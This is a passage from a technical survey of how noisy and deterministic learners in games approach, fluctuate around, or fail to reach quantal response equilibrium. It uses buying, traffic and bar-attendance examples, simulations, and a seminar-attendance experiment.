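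If there are several QREs, chance can also decide which one learners reach. *Stochastic adaptive learning with committed players in games with strict Nash equilibria* (Funai, 2023) analyses a general model that overlaps with stochastic fictitious play, experience-weighted attraction and learning from chosen options only. Players keep a fixed logit precision while their learning steps shrink. Under Funai's conditions, learners have some probability of ending up at any logit QRE that corresponds to a strict Nash equilibrium (one where any deviation would make a player worse off).

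Funai also shows how a few people who never learn can determine which convention the learners adopt. Two newcomers to a city have to choose a side when they pass other pedestrians on a narrow street, and sometimes they meet a local who always keeps to the same side. If precision is high enough and each newcomer meets the other in fewer than half of their encounters, both are certain to end up following the local custom, even if they don't know the local exists.

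### Learning only from the options chosen

Everything up to this point has mostly relied on people finding out what they would have earned by choosing differently. Cominetti, Melo and Sorin (2010), in *A payoff-based learning procedure and its application to traffic games*, remove this assumption. Their players keep a separate estimate for each option. After each round, they revise the estimate for the option they chose and leave the others as they were. The average motion is

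d(estimate)/dt = (probability of choosing the option) × (expected payoff − estimate)

Logit choice gives every option a positive probability, so the estimates settle only when each equals its option's expected payoff. These resting points are exactly the logit QREs. Ignoring forgone payoffs slows learning about rarely chosen options but does not bias it.

Cominetti and colleagues prove that learning converges with probability one if 2ωθ < 1, where θ is the most that one player's switch can change another player's payoff, and ω is the largest total precision of any player's opponents. In the buying model with N people, a switch changes someone else's payoff by |j|/(N − 1), and each person has N − 1 opponents with precision β, so the condition becomes 2β|j| < 1. The example with β = 2 and j = 0.5 does not meet this condition, but the condition is sufficient, not necessary. The example does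 meet a less strict condition that they derive for traffic, which becomes β|j| < 2 here.

In the traffic application, drivers choose among parallel routes every day and observe only their own travel time. For identical drivers, the proof of convergence requires β times the largest delay caused by one extra car to be less than 2/(N − 1), or 0.02 with 101 drivers. If the same product is below 2, there is only one QRE. Extensive simulations suggested that drivers reach it, but Cominetti and colleagues could prove this only for drivers who start close enough to it. This kind of learning probably converges more often than the theorems guarantee.

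Bravo changes the weights so that each estimate is the plain average of the payoffs from that option. People then put more weight on new information about options they have rarely tried. The resting points are the same and the general convergence condition still applies. However, Bravo gives examples in which the probability of converging is zero.

### Noisy directional learning

The models above assume the logit rule, or disturbances that produce something like it. In *Noisy Directional Learning and the Logit Equilibrium*, Anderson, Goeree and Holt (2004) derive the rule from different behaviour. Their players choose a number, such as a price or a level of effort, and keep adjusting it in whichever direction currently raises their expected payoff, without using attractions. They move faster where the payoff is steeper, and normally distributed noise disturbs every move.

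Let f(x) be the density of a player's choices at x, π(x) the expected payoff and σ² the variance of the noise per unit of time. Payoff-seeking carries choices uphill at a rate of π′(x)f(x), while noise spreads them out from crowded regions to emptier ones at a rate of (σ²/2)f′(x). The distribution stops changing when the two flows cancel:

(σ²/2) f′(x) = π′(x) f(x)

Dividing by f(x) and integrating shows that f(x) is proportional to exp(2π(x)/σ²). This is the logit rule for a continuous choice, with precision β = 2/σ². For instance, if the payoff is −(x − 5)² and σ = 1, choices form a bell curve around 5 with a standard deviation of 0.5. In a game, each player's expected payoff depends on the other players' distributions, so the distributions must be consistent with one another, as in a QRE.

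Anderson and colleagues prove that this process converges to a logit equilibrium in potential games, using the same combination of potential and entropy as a Lyapunov function. One example is a team project where everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort in the group. Any common level of effort is a Nash equilibrium as long as the reward is worth the effort, because working harder than the others doesn't raise the reward and working less lowers it. But the logit equilibrium is unique, so noisy directional learners reach it from any starting point.

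The model assumes that players respond to the whole distribution of other people's choices rather than to their latest opponent's choice. Anderson and colleagues were thinking of experiments that match people at random each round, where experienced players have good reason not to react to a single encounter.

### When forgone payoffs count only in part

Learners in the buying model have one attraction instead of two separate estimates, and a non-buyer enters Δs into it. With Δ below 1, the resting point is no longer the logit QRE. If the true payoff from buying is s and the person buys with probability p(a), the average payoff entered is p(a)s + (1 − p(a))Δs. For small μ, the attraction therefore settles where

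a = [Δ + (1 − Δ)p(a)]s

When Δ = 1, the equation reduces to a = s and the person buys with the QRE probability. For other values of Δ, we can solve it numerically. The table shows the resulting probabilities of buying when β = 2.

| True payoff from buying | Δ = 0 | Δ = 0.5 | Δ = 1 (logit QRE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 87% | 88% |
| −1 | 34% | 23% | 12% |

The effect is small for a good product and large for a bad one. When buying pays 1, people buy most of the time, so they usually record the full payoff and their attraction to buying falls only to 0.84. When buying pays −1, they mostly stay out. With Δ = 0, they record a zero each time they stay out, and each zero makes buying seem a little less bad than it is. Their attraction settles at −0.34, and they buy almost three times as often as in the QRE.

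The gap remains even when people choose more precisely. At β = 10, a person facing a payoff of −1 would almost never buy in the QRE, but would still buy 16% of the time with Δ = 0. Social influence can also amplify these extra purchases. In the example with δ = −1, j = 0.5 and β = 2, about 36% of people buy if Δ = 0, compared with 13.4% in the QRE.

Cominetti and colleagues' players also ignore forgone payoffs but have no such bias, because they don't change their estimate for an option they didn't choose. The resting point moves when learners treat an unobserved payoff as smaller than it was. The new resting point still satisfies the conditions for a regular QRE, since buying is always more likely when it pays more and has a probability above one half only when it pays more than staying out. But it isn't a logit QRE, so an economist who fitted a logit rule would estimate a precision of about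 1.7 from the good product and 0.7 from the bad one, when the true value is 2 in both cases.

### Should experience make people more precise?

All of these learners keep the same β forever, which is hard to accept if their noise represents mistakes. After a thousand rounds in which buying has lost about 0.93 each time, people in the running example should know that buying is a bad idea, yet they still buy 13% of the time. Fudenberg and Kreps instead assume that players are "asymptotically myopic", meaning that their choices fall short of the best one available by an amount that shrinks to zero.

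A fixed β can be defended if the noise comes from fresh payoff shocks, as in their own model. In that case β measures how much people's circumstances vary from day to day, and there is no reason to expect experience to change that. This is probably the most consistent defence, but it means giving up the idea that QRE describes mistakes.

Leonardos and Piliouras suggest another, that trying apparently worse options is a rational way to gather information. This makes sense for drivers who know only the route they took, particularly if traffic changes. It is much less convincing when Δ = 1, because people then learn what buying would have paid even if they don't buy.

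Mistakes may persist because choosing carefully takes effort every time, however familiar the options are. Anderson and colleagues add curiosity, boredom and a desire for change to the possible sources of noise. They note that estimates from laboratory data show significantly more noise than Nash equilibrium allows, and they propose the logit equilibrium specifically for behaviour that has stabilized, as in the last rounds of an experiment. But people could still be noisy in those rounds while their precision continues to rise, so testing whether it has stopped would require comparing estimates of β from earlier and later rounds.

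If precision rises slowly compared with the speed of learning, attractions have time to adjust and the population can stay near the QRE for its current β. The QRE then describes a stage on the way to Nash equilibrium. But Leonardos and Piliouras show that a small change in precision can make a QRE disappear and send learners to a different one, and that a period of extra noise can leave everyone much better or much worse off after it ends. In some games, higher precision can also stop learners from settling at all.

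## Why the long-run state fluctuates, and by how much

Learners with a constant learning rate keep fluctuating around a QRE. Part of the movement is due to chance, since the number of buyers varies from round to round even if nobody's attraction changes.

The rest of the movement comes from learning. A chance rise in buying changes the payoff everyone records, which affects what they do next. People who see only a few others can also err because their sample may not be typical of the population.

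### Feedback from one round to the next

Suppose that everyone is identical, uses the logit rule and responds only to the last round (μ = 1 and Δ = 1). Let p be the probability of buying in the QRE. If the fraction of buyers happens to exceed p by a small amount d, the payoff from buying rises by jd. The logit curve has a slope of βp(1 − p), so the expected fraction of buyers in the next round exceeds p by κd, where

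κ = βjp(1 − p)

This is the feedback slope. With p = 40% and κ = 0.9, if 42% buy in one round, 41.8% are expected to buy in the next.

The actual fraction also contains a new chance error, because each person draws their choice separately. The variance of this error is p(1 − p)/N, and it is independent of everything that happened before. If V is the variance of the fraction of buyers in the stationary state, it must be the same from one round to the next, so

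V = κ²V + p(1 − p)/N

and therefore

V = p(1 − p) / [N(1 − κ²)]

With 1,000 people, p = 40% and no feedback, the share of people who buy has a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points. When κ = 0.9, the standard deviation is 3.6 points, so in most rounds between 33% and 47% of people buy. This happens, for example, when β = 2, j = 1.875 and δ = −0.953.

A slope of −0.9 gives the same standard deviation, but the feedback is negative, so a busy round puts people off and a quiet one tends to come next. With positive feedback, another busy round tends to follow.

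If people's tastes differ, the average of p(1 − p) across people replaces p(1 − p) in both formulas. This makes the fluctuations smaller for a given κ. If 40% of people always buy and the rest never do, there are no fluctuations. *A refined mean field approximation of synchronous discrete-time population models* (Gast, Latella and Massink, 2018) proves a general version of the variance formula for populations in which everyone updates at once and there can be any number of possible states.

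The formula treats the logit curve as a straight line near the QRE, which is reasonable only when fluctuations are small. It also requires κ to be between −1 and 1. As κ approaches either limit, the predicted variance goes to infinity, which is impossible for a fraction between zero and one.

### Slower learning

With a learning rate below 1, the attraction moves only part of the way towards the latest payoff. If it is above its resting point by a small amount, it keeps 1 − μ of that deviation and gets another μκ of it back through the behaviour of others. The slope from one round to the next becomes

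r = 1 − μ + μκ

We cannot simply put r in place of κ in the variance formula, because slower learning also reduces the effect of each chance error on the attraction. Following the error through both steps gives

V = [p(1 − p)/N] × [1 + μ²κ²/(1 − r²)]

The 1 in the second bracket comes from the current round's individual draws, which no learning rule can remove. The other term comes from changes in the attraction. When μ = 1, the formula reduces to the earlier one.

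The table uses the same example, with N = 1,000, p = 40% and κ = 0.9.

| Learning rate μ | Standard deviation of the fraction of buyers | Rounds for half of a deviation in the attraction to fade |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 points | 7 |
| 0.5 | 2.7 points | 14 |
| 0.1 | 1.8 points | 69 |
| 0.01 | 1.6 points | 690 |

Slow learners fluctuate less, but each movement in their attractions lasts longer. Someone who watched them for 50 rounds might mistake a temporary deviation for a new equilibrium.

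When feedback is negative, fluctuations shrink more quickly as learning slows. If κ = −0.9, reducing μ from 1 to 0.5 lowers the standard deviation from 3.6 points to 1.7, because people no longer overreact to each busy or quiet round.

When the learning rate μ is small, the standard deviation of the attraction is roughly proportional to √μ. Halving the fluctuations in people's choice probabilities therefore requires cutting the learning rate to about a quarter of its value. *Computing the Bias of Constant-step Stochastic Approximation with Markovian Noise* (Allmeier and Gast, 2024) describes the same scaling for a wide class of learning processes.

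### Two players who learn from batches of rounds

Fluctuations do not require a large population. Galla (2009), in *Intrinsic noise in game dynamical learning*, studied two players who meet repeatedly and learn from each other's actions. They keep a score q for each option and update it after every batch of B rounds:

new q = (1 − λ) × old q + the option's average payoff over the batch

The average gives full weight to what the option would have earned in rounds when the player didn't choose it. λ is the rate of memory loss. Players choose each option with probability proportional to exp(Γq), where q is the option's score and Γ measures how strongly players respond to scores.

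If the scores stop changing, λq must equal the option's expected payoff. Then Γq is Γ/λ times the expected payoff, so the resting point is a logit QRE with precision β = Γ/λ. These players are the same as the learners in the buying model, with μ = λ and an attraction equal to λ times the difference between scores.

One of Galla's examples is the prisoner's dilemma. Each player earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other player gets nothing. When the opponent defects with probability d, defecting earns 2 − d more than cooperating, so the QRE satisfies

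d = 1/(1 + exp(−(Γ/λ)(2 − d)))

With Γ = λ = 0.5, the solution is about 77%. In the only Nash equilibrium both players always defect.

Galla found that players defect less when they lose memory faster. At Γ = 0.5, the equation gives 90% defection for λ = 0.25 and 70% for λ = 0.75. Defection falls because raising λ with Γ fixed lowers precision, not because of forgetting itself. If Γ rose in proportion to λ, players would forget faster and still defect 77% of the time.

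If batches were infinitely long, players would learn their opponent's exact probabilities and settle at the QRE. With finite batches, they see only a sample, so an opponent who defects 77% of the time might defect in six rounds out of ten, or in all ten. Galla approximated the effect of these sampling errors by expanding the learning equations in powers of B^(−1/2). The first term describes noiseless learning, and the next describes fluctuations around its resting point.

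The spread of the players' defection probabilities is proportional to B^(−1/2), so making the batches four times as long halves it. For Γ = λ = 0.5, the approximation implies a standard deviation of about 1.4 percentage points with batches of 10 and 0.4 points with batches of 100. Galla simulated learning with batches of 10, 100 and 1,000, and the theory predicted the resulting distributions very accurately. So in this game the QRE is a good guide to what players do at any moment as well as on average.

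### Cycles that noise keeps going

In other games, the fluctuations are larger and have a regular rhythm. Galla's second example is rock-paper-scissors, where a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. At the QRE, players choose each option a third of the time. With Γ = 0.1 and λ = 0.01, noiseless learners spiral into this equilibrium. Each turn takes about 108 updates and shrinks their distance from the equilibrium by about 60%.

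With finite batches, the players never settle at the equilibrium. Sampling errors keep pushing them away, and they circle it as they return. Galla (2011), in *Cycles of cooperation and defection in imperfect learning*, explains that these random pushes and the circling return together produce sustained cycles. Similarly, a pendulum that someone knocks at random moments still swings mostly at its own frequency.

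These cycles can be large. With batches of 10, the linear approximation gives a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points for the probability of choosing rock, five times that for defection in the prisoner's dilemma with the same batch size. The equilibrium would still describe the players' average behaviour well, but an opponent could often profit from knowing where they were in the cycle.

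Some learners would cycle even without noise, and two tests distinguish their cycles from noise-driven ones. Noise-driven cycles shrink as batches get longer, while the others approach a fixed size. Noise-driven cycles also have no common timing across separate runs, so averaging many runs makes them disappear. In the 2011 paper, the average of 100 runs closely followed the path of noiseless learning, although individual runs continued to swing.

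That paper applies the method to a repeated prisoner's dilemma with three strategies: always cooperate, always defect, and tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. Players kept swinging between cooperation and defection under conditions where learning without noise would settle down. With small batches, they wandered over almost the entire range of possible strategies. The theory predicted the rhythm of these swings well for moderate and large batches, reasonably well for batches of 10, and less accurately for batches smaller than 10.

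People in experiments usually learn after every round, which corresponds to a batch of one. Bladon and Galla (2011), in *Learning to play public good games*, tested this case with groups of three players. Each player could contribute to a common fund, take a share without contributing, or stay out for a small guaranteed payment. When players updated every round, the theory was only approximate, but it predicted the main frequency of the cycles fairly well. Bladon and Galla also compared groups of three, four and five, with players updating every 100 rounds, and found weaker cycles in the larger groups. They suggest that this is because a larger group has more possible payoffs between the best and the worst, so payoffs jump less from round to round.

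Sanders, Galla and Shapiro (2011), in *Effects of noise on convergent game learning dynamics*, used similar methods for players of matching pennies who don't follow the logit rule. These players adjust their strategies towards higher payoffs but are also pulled back towards their past strategies. Each round's variance again equals a part carried over from the last round plus new noise. The predicted variance went to infinity as the parameters approached the point where noiseless learning stops settling. In simulations it levelled off instead, because probabilities cannot go below zero or above one.

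Sanders and colleagues also found that fluctuations can affect who wins. In matching pennies, both players earn zero on average in equilibrium. But if the players learn at different rates, their fluctuations can become correlated, and one player makes a profit at the other's expense. This happened even with parameters for which noiseless learning settles at the equilibrium.

### Why the average is slightly off

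The fluctuations usually don't average out to the QRE, because the logit rule is curved. When people buy less than half the time, the curve bends upwards, so a rise in the attraction increases buying by more than an equal fall reduces it, and fluctuations push average buying up. Above one half, the curve bends downwards and fluctuations lower the average.

For people who respond only to the last round, the results of Gast and colleagues imply that average buying exceeds the QRE by approximately

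κ²(1 − 2p) / [2N(1 − κ)(1 − κ²)]

With N = 1,000, p = 40% and κ = 0.9, the shift in the average is 0.4 percentage points and the standard deviation is 3.6 points. The shift shrinks in proportion to 1/N, but the standard deviation only in proportion to 1/√N, so in large populations the fluctuations are much easier to notice than the shift.

Slower learning also reduces the shift, to only 0.04 points in the same example with μ = 0.1. Allmeier and Gast prove that the shift is proportional to the learning rate for small rates, if the learning equations are smooth and have a single stable resting point. Averaging over more rounds removes the variance but not the shift, so even an infinitely long simulation would give a slightly wrong answer.

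Someone estimating the QRE by simulation can remove most of the error by running the simulation at two learning rates, one half the other, such as 0.1 and 0.05. Doubling the average from the slower run and subtracting the average from the faster one cancels the errors proportional to μ. *Stationary Bias and Extrapolation in Nonlinear Two-Timescale Stochastic Approximation* (Madhusudanarao and Singh, 2026) shows that the correction needs different weights in some cases when two quantities adapt at different speeds.

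The average can shift much more if each person sees only a small sample of other people. *Sampling Logit Equilibrium and Endogenous Payoff Distortion* (Osawa, 2026) studies an infinite population in which everyone observes k randomly chosen others, estimates payoffs from that sample and chooses by the logit rule. Different people make different sampling errors, so the errors cause no fluctuations in the population as a whole. But each person applies the curved logit rule to an estimate that contains error, and this changes the equilibrium.

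In the buying example where the QRE is 40%, about 41% of people would buy if each saw 100 others, and about 45% would buy if each saw only 10. Osawa shows that in games with two options and linear payoffs, sampling errors generally make the population behave as if it had an extra preference for the worse option. They add to the number of people who already choose that option under the logit rule.

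Nonlinear payoffs create a second effect. Suppose a road gets disproportionately slower as traffic increases. Drivers who estimate the delay from small samples will overestimate its average, because samples with too much traffic raise the estimate more than samples with too little lower it. Osawa notes that this effect depends on how people form their estimates, so it might disappear if they used another method.

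An economist who ignored small samples would see more people than expected choosing the worse option and conclude that their precision was low. In the example with samples of 10, some of the apparent imprecision would come from a lack of information.

### Rare large deviations

Most fluctuations are small, but if people always have some chance of choosing either option, a large one will eventually happen. In *Fixation and escape times in stochastic game learning*, Realpe-Gomez, Szczesny and colleagues (2011) measured how long this takes by starting learners exactly at a resting point and counting the updates until the learners had moved a given distance away. This escape time depends on whether learners without noise would return to the resting point after a small push.

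| Resting point | What noiseless learners do after a small push | How the escape time grows with batch size |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | Return | Exponentially |
| Neutral | Neither return nor move further away | In proportion |
| Unstable | Move further away | Logarithmically |

For a stable point, their formula gives an average escape time of approximately

T = [1/(2c)] × √(π/w) × exp(w)

where c is the share of a deviation that disappears each round and w is the square of the distance divided by twice the variance. The variance is proportional to 1/B for batches and 1/N for populations, so w grows in proportion to B or N and the escape time grows exponentially.

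In the buying example with κ = 0.9 and μ = 0.1, c is 0.01. With 500 people, the probability of buying takes a few thousand rounds to move 4 percentage points away from the QRE. With 1,000 people it takes more than 100,000 rounds, and with 2,000 people it takes hundreds of millions. Doubling the population modestly reduces typical fluctuations but makes large ones far less common.

Escape from an unstable point is fast even with little noise. Realpe-Gomez and colleagues give the example of two players competing for a prize, each of whom can fight for it (hawk) or give way (dove). If the players start with identical strategies and have perfect memory, noiseless learning takes both to a 50–50 mixture of hawk and dove and keeps them there. But a small sampling error makes one player slightly more aggressive, which makes the other more cautious, and they end up as one hawk and one dove. Making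 batches ten times as long delays the escape by only about 460 updates in this example, where the response to scores is 0.01.

When there is only one stable state, learners who make a large deviation eventually come back. When there are several, a large enough deviation may lead them to settle in another state instead. The earlier group of three buyers, with δ = −1, j = 2 and β = 4, can settle at a QRE with either 2% or 98% buying. If they respond only to the last round and nobody buys at first, it takes 66 rounds on average before everybody buys. With five people and the same parameters, it takes about 290.

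Formulas for fluctuations around a single state leave out these switches. Gast and colleagues warn that their approximation is likely to be inaccurate for small populations with more than one stable state. In one of their examples, the population could end up permanently in either of two states. The predictions were still far from the exact values with 10 members and became very accurate only with many more. A small group's long-run average may therefore include periods spent near different QREs.

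## Deterministic learners who respond only to the sign of an attraction

Choices fluctuate around a QRE because people choose partly by chance. The sign rule removes chance from the decision, so a population can settle with the same people buying in every round. Whether this fixed outcome is a Nash equilibrium depends largely on what people learn when they don't buy.

### The case for the sign rule

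The sign rule is simple and has no precision parameter to estimate. It also maximizes the expected payoff in the current round, given what the person believes. Logit choosers sometimes pass up an option that they correctly expect to be better, and gain nothing by doing so.

The rule doesn't require accurate beliefs either. Suppose the fraction of buyers has settled at η, and everyone's attraction has the same sign as the payoff they would get from buying. The buyers are then exactly the people with x > −δ − jη, which is the condition for a Nash equilibrium. Someone who would lose 0.6 by buying but expects to lose only 0.3 still correctly decides not to buy.

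Experience might also bring people closer to the sign rule. *Endogenous Barriers to Learning* (2023) quotes McKelvey and Palfrey as expecting players to estimate payoffs more precisely as they observe more of them. If mistakes come from poor estimates, experienced players should make few.

Finally, behaviour that looks random to an outsider may reflect only differences in taste. In the earlier example with δ = −1, j = 0.5 and β = 2, identical logit choosers buy 13.4% of the time. Suppose instead that everyone follows the sign rule but tastes vary, and that the share of people with a taste above any value z is 1/(1 + exp(2z)). The equation for η is the same as before, so 13.4% buy again, but now they are the same people in every round.

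Gordon, Nadal and colleagues (2007), in *Discrete Choices under Social Influence*, give the conditions under which two such populations have the same overall demand. The distribution of fixed tastes must match the noisy choosers' probabilities, the noisy choosers must keep responding to a short-sighted estimate of demand, and the population must be infinite. Even then, the fixed tastes lead to a Nash equilibrium, while the noisy choices lead to something similar to a QRE.

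### Simulations with 1,000 buyers

Semeshenko and colleagues tested whether learners who follow the sign rule reach a Nash equilibrium. They simulated populations of 1,000 people and repeated each simulation with 100 different draws of tastes. The distribution of tastes is triangular, highest at x = −1.41 and falling in a straight line to zero at x = 2.83, so enthusiasts are rare. They used j = 1, where there is one Nash equilibrium at any price, and j = 4, where there are two stable equilibria at some prices.

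They compared two kinds of learners:

- **Payoff learners** are the learners described so far, who keep a running estimate of the payoff from buying without knowing what determines it.
- **Fraction learners** know their own taste, the price and the strength of social influence. They estimate only the fraction of buyers and calculate the payoff from that. Those who don't buy enter only Δ times the true fraction.

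Each population started with optimistic, pessimistic or random beliefs. Optimistic payoff learners began with attractions between 0 and 1, pessimistic ones with attractions between −1 and 0, and random ones with attractions between −1 and 1. Among fraction learners, optimists expected everyone to buy, pessimists expected nobody to buy, and the rest each started with a random guess.

The two kinds of learners behave identically when Δ = 1. Semeshenko and colleagues simulated this case with μ = 1, so that learners responded only to the last round, and every population reached a Nash equilibrium. Starting beliefs made no difference when j = 1, but when j = 4 and δ was between about −2.59 and −1.70, optimistic populations ended with everybody buying and pessimistic ones ended at the equilibrium with few buyers.

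Random starts could lead to either equilibrium. The outcome is most sensitive to the start at δ = −1.83, where the stable equilibria have 12.5% and 100% buying and the tipping point between them is exactly 50%. If 52% of a large population buy in the first round, everybody eventually buys, but if 48% do, only 12.5% end up buying. An average over many such populations might be close to 50%, although no single population would stay near 50%.

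For Δ below 1, they used μ = 0.5. The table shows the fraction of buyers in typical single populations that started with random beliefs.

| Setting | Nash equilibrium | Payoff learners, Δ = 0.5 | Payoff learners, Δ = 0 | Fraction learners, Δ = 0.5 | Fraction learners, Δ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| j = 1, δ = 1.1 | 100% | 100% | 52% | 100% | 98.5% |
| j = 1, δ = −0.5 | 40% | 40% | 20% | 38% | 37% |
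| j = 4, δ = −1.5 | 100% | 100% | 9.5% | 62% | 29% |

(The Nash equation gives 42% in the second row for an infinite population. The 40% is for one simulated draw of tastes.)

Payoff learners with Δ = 0.5 do as well as those who count forgone payoffs in full, because non-buyers' attractions settle at half the true payoff, which has the right sign. With Δ = 0, they end up far from the Nash equilibrium, even though each setting in the table has only one equilibrium. *Choice under social influence*, an earlier chapter on the same model, reported that pure reinforcement learning can prevent a population from reaching a unique equilibrium.

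### A non-buyer who never learns

In the first row of the table, about half the population buys, so someone with average taste (x = 0) would get a payoff of 1.1 + 0.5 = 1.6 from buying in every round. If their attraction starts at −0.4, as in the earlier example of a non-buyer who ignores forgone payoffs, it halves every round. After ten rounds it is only −0.0004, but it never becomes positive, so they never buy.

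At this point the person is almost indifferent, and a tiny push would make them buy and find out how good the product is. But the sign rule maximizes only this round's expected payoff, which doesn't include the value of what they would learn by buying.

Only people who start with a positive attraction ever buy, so starting beliefs limit sales. In the population with 52% buying, just over half happened to start with a positive attraction. Pessimistic payoff learners never buy, however good or cheap the product is. Optimistic ones end up close to the Nash outcome, because everybody tries the product at first and only people who lose money give up. This depends on conditions staying the same, because people who had already given up would not come back if the price later fell.

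When social influence is strong, non-buyers who never learn also drive away people who do. In the third row, everybody would buy in the Nash equilibrium, but at most about half the population ever tries the product. With 50% buying, the payoff is positive for only 62% of people. If those who started out buying keep reconsidering whether it pays, the fraction of buyers falls from 50% to 31%, then to 18%, 12% and 9%, and finally settles at about 7%. (In the second row, the same calculation gives about 17%. The simulated values of 9.5% and 20% are a little higher, but they come from single populations.)

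When 9.5% of people buy, as in the simulation, most non-buyers would lose money by buying. About 16% of the population would gain from buying, but roughly half of them are stuck with a negative attraction. If everyone in that 16% bought, buying would become worthwhile for 22%, then 27%, and eventually everyone. The mistakes of about 7% of people therefore keep more than 90% from buying.

### When it helps to know more

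Fraction learners know more about their payoffs than payoff learners do. This helps them when Δ = 0, but leaves them worse off when Δ = 0.5 and social influence is strong. The reason lies in what Δ multiplies. Suppose j = 4, δ = −1.5 and 60% of people buy. The next table shows the values that two people's attractions would approach if they stayed out.

| | Average taste (x = 0) | Enthusiast (x = 2) |
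|---|---|---|
| True payoff from buying | 0.9 | 2.9 |
| Payoff learner, Δ = 0.5 | 0.45 | 1.45 |
| Fraction learner, Δ = 0.5 | −0.3 | 1.7 |
| Payoff learner, Δ = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fraction learner, Δ = 0 | −1.5 | 0.5 |

A payoff learner with Δ = 0.5 halves the whole payoff, which can't turn a gain into a loss. A fraction learner halves only the social part, so the person with average taste acts as if 30% of people were buying instead of 60%, and at 30% buying would bring a loss. The fraction learner's estimate of the enthusiast's payoff is closer to the truth than the payoff learner's, but its estimate for the person with average taste has the wrong sign.

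With Δ = 0, payoff learners who stay out have no basis for estimating what they would gain by buying. Fraction learners who stay out act as if nobody else buys, but they still know their own taste, so the enthusiast still expects to gain 0.5 and buys. This is why fraction learners reach 98.5% in the first row of the simulation results, while payoff learners reach only 52%.

Pessimistic fraction learners reach the same outcome that fully informed pessimists would if social influence were only jΔ. With j = 4, δ = −1.5 and Δ = 0.5, about 15% of them buy, compared with 62% in the population that started with random beliefs. For everybody to buy whatever their starting beliefs, δ has to exceed 1.41 − jΔ, which is −0.59 here. With full information, δ would only have to exceed −1.70.

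These results depend on how Semeshenko and colleagues model poor information. They assume that non-buyers know less than buyers, which is plausible, but they also assume that this always makes non-buyers underestimate the number of buyers. Someone who rarely uses a telephone network might just as easily overestimate its popularity. The finding that extra knowledge can hurt is therefore less general than the finding that people who never try something can't correct a mistaken belief about it.

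### Do real people get stuck?

Semeshenko also worked with experimental economists to see how people behave when they have little information. In *Coordination and self-organization in social systems*, Semeshenko, Garapin and colleagues had groups of 16 people decide in each of 15 rounds whether to attend an imaginary seminar. Attending paid 200 if attendance reached a person's private threshold and nothing otherwise. Staying out paid 50. Each group played four versions of the game at once, with different thresholds.

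In one treatment, people saw only their own earnings, so those who stayed out learned nothing about attendance, as with Δ = 0. Attendance still reached 12 out of 16 in one version and 15 in another, and it never collapsed to the lowest equilibrium. In the other two versions it was still fluctuating after 15 rounds, because people kept trying the seminar to see whether enough others were coming.

Only one person clearly never learned. In the version with 12 attending, this person had a threshold of nine and stayed out of the seminar in every round, although attending would have paid off. Another person would have gained by attending whatever the others did, but stayed out after misunderstanding what a threshold of zero meant. With both of them, attendance would have been 14, which is a Nash equilibrium.

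The human participants had a better reason to try attending than the simulated payoff learners did. They knew that attending could earn them 200 instead of 50, so it was worth trying even for a single round if the chance of success was above 25%. A simulated learner with a negative attraction has no information about this possible gain.

The experimenters first modelled these choices with the sign rule plus occasional random errors, which reproduced the general pattern. For the treatment with the least information, a probabilistic rule fitted better, in which people choose each option with a probability proportional to the total payoff it has earned them. This rule gives weight to older rounds, although the participants said they had considered only the latest one. The better fit is weak evidence against the sign rule, because the experimenters adjusted both models to fit the attendance of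 a single small group. Semeshenko, Garapin and colleagues (2009), in *Information-driven coordination*, conclude more cautiously that people can coordinate with private information alone, but not on the best equilibrium.

### Replacing the sign rule with logit choice

The simulated non-buyer can start buying if their choices are slightly random. Suppose the person whose attraction starts at −0.4 now chooses by the logit rule with β = 2, and nothing else changes. The table shows their chance of buying in each round if they have not bought before.

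| Round | Attraction | Probability of buying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.4 | 31% |
| 2 | −0.2 | 40% |
| 3 | −0.1 | 45% |
| 4 | −0.05 | 48% |
| 5 | −0.025 | 49% |

They have a 94% chance of buying at least once in the first five rounds. If they first buy in the third round and receive 1.6, their attraction rises from −0.1 to 0.75 and their probability of buying to 82%. When a whole population with j = 1 and δ = 1.1 learns slowly in this way, more than 90% buy in a typical round. This is close to the logit QRE, and much closer to the Nash equilibrium than the 52% who buy under the sign rule. Noisy choosers end up with better beliefs, even though they make more mistakes given those beliefs.

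Logit choosers remain stuck forever only if their precision β is infinite. Even when β is large but finite, an attraction that halves every round soon becomes small compared with 1/β, and the person then buys almost half the time. Making β ten times as large delays this by only three or four rounds.

Uniform errors also work, but they take longer. If people choose at random 10% of the time, a non-buyer buys by mistake in 5% of rounds, so the first purchase takes 20 rounds on average. After that purchase, their attraction is positive and the sign rule keeps them buying.

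The quick escape under logit choice depends on non-buyers gradually forgetting their pessimism. In the model of Cominetti and colleagues, where estimates of untried options don't change, non-buyers' attraction would stay at −0.4. At β = 2 they would still buy 31% of the time and soon learn, but at β = 20 they would buy about once in 3,000 rounds, so high precision has nearly the same effect as the sign rule.

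Forgetting also has a cost, since people forget bad experiences as well and return too often to products that lose them money.

### The link to quantal response equilibrium

Semeshenko and colleagues acknowledge that their decision rule has the drawback of ignoring the size of an attraction. They mention related work on customers who choose among several sellers and become more uncertain as their attraction approaches zero. In that model, several equilibria exist, which leads to a transition between customers who move from seller to seller and customers who stay loyal to one.

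The same remarks report the finding, mentioned at the start, that probabilistic choosers typically end up fluctuating close to a QRE. When their choices were uncertain enough, the choosers could also reach a "more complex stationary state", which the paper doesn't describe. This is slightly surprising, because strong noise in logit choice usually simplifies outcomes by leaving only one equilibrium.

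They promised a detailed analysis in a later paper by Nadal, Gordon and Semeshenko, but it does not seem to have appeared. Neither Semeshenko's *Curriculum Vitæ* (2025) nor the *Jean-Pierre Nadal* page on RePEc, an index of economics research, lists a matching paper. The nearest title is Semeshenko's 2009 book *Interacting learning agents*.

Their statement about QRE therefore lacks the parameter values or measurements needed to judge what distance they mean by "close". It agrees with the convergence results and fluctuation formulas for logit learners when Δ = 1 and learning is slow. It is harder to accept for learners who ignore forgone payoffs, since such learners can settle far from the logit QRE.

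## When noisy learners cycle instead of settling

Learners won't necessarily reach a QRE, even though one exists. If they react strongly enough to one another, they can overshoot the equilibrium in every round. This can happen even when they count forgone payoffs in full and the population is too large for chance to matter.

Suppose the good is entry to a crowded bar, with δ = 2 and j = −4. Everyone has the same taste, so the payoff from buying is 2 − 4η, which is positive only if less than half the population buys. With β = 8, the only QRE has exactly half the population buying. The feedback slope derived earlier is κ = 8 × (−4) × 0.25 = −8. So if people respond only to the last round, one extra percentage point of buyers lowers the expected fraction of buyers in the next round by eight points.

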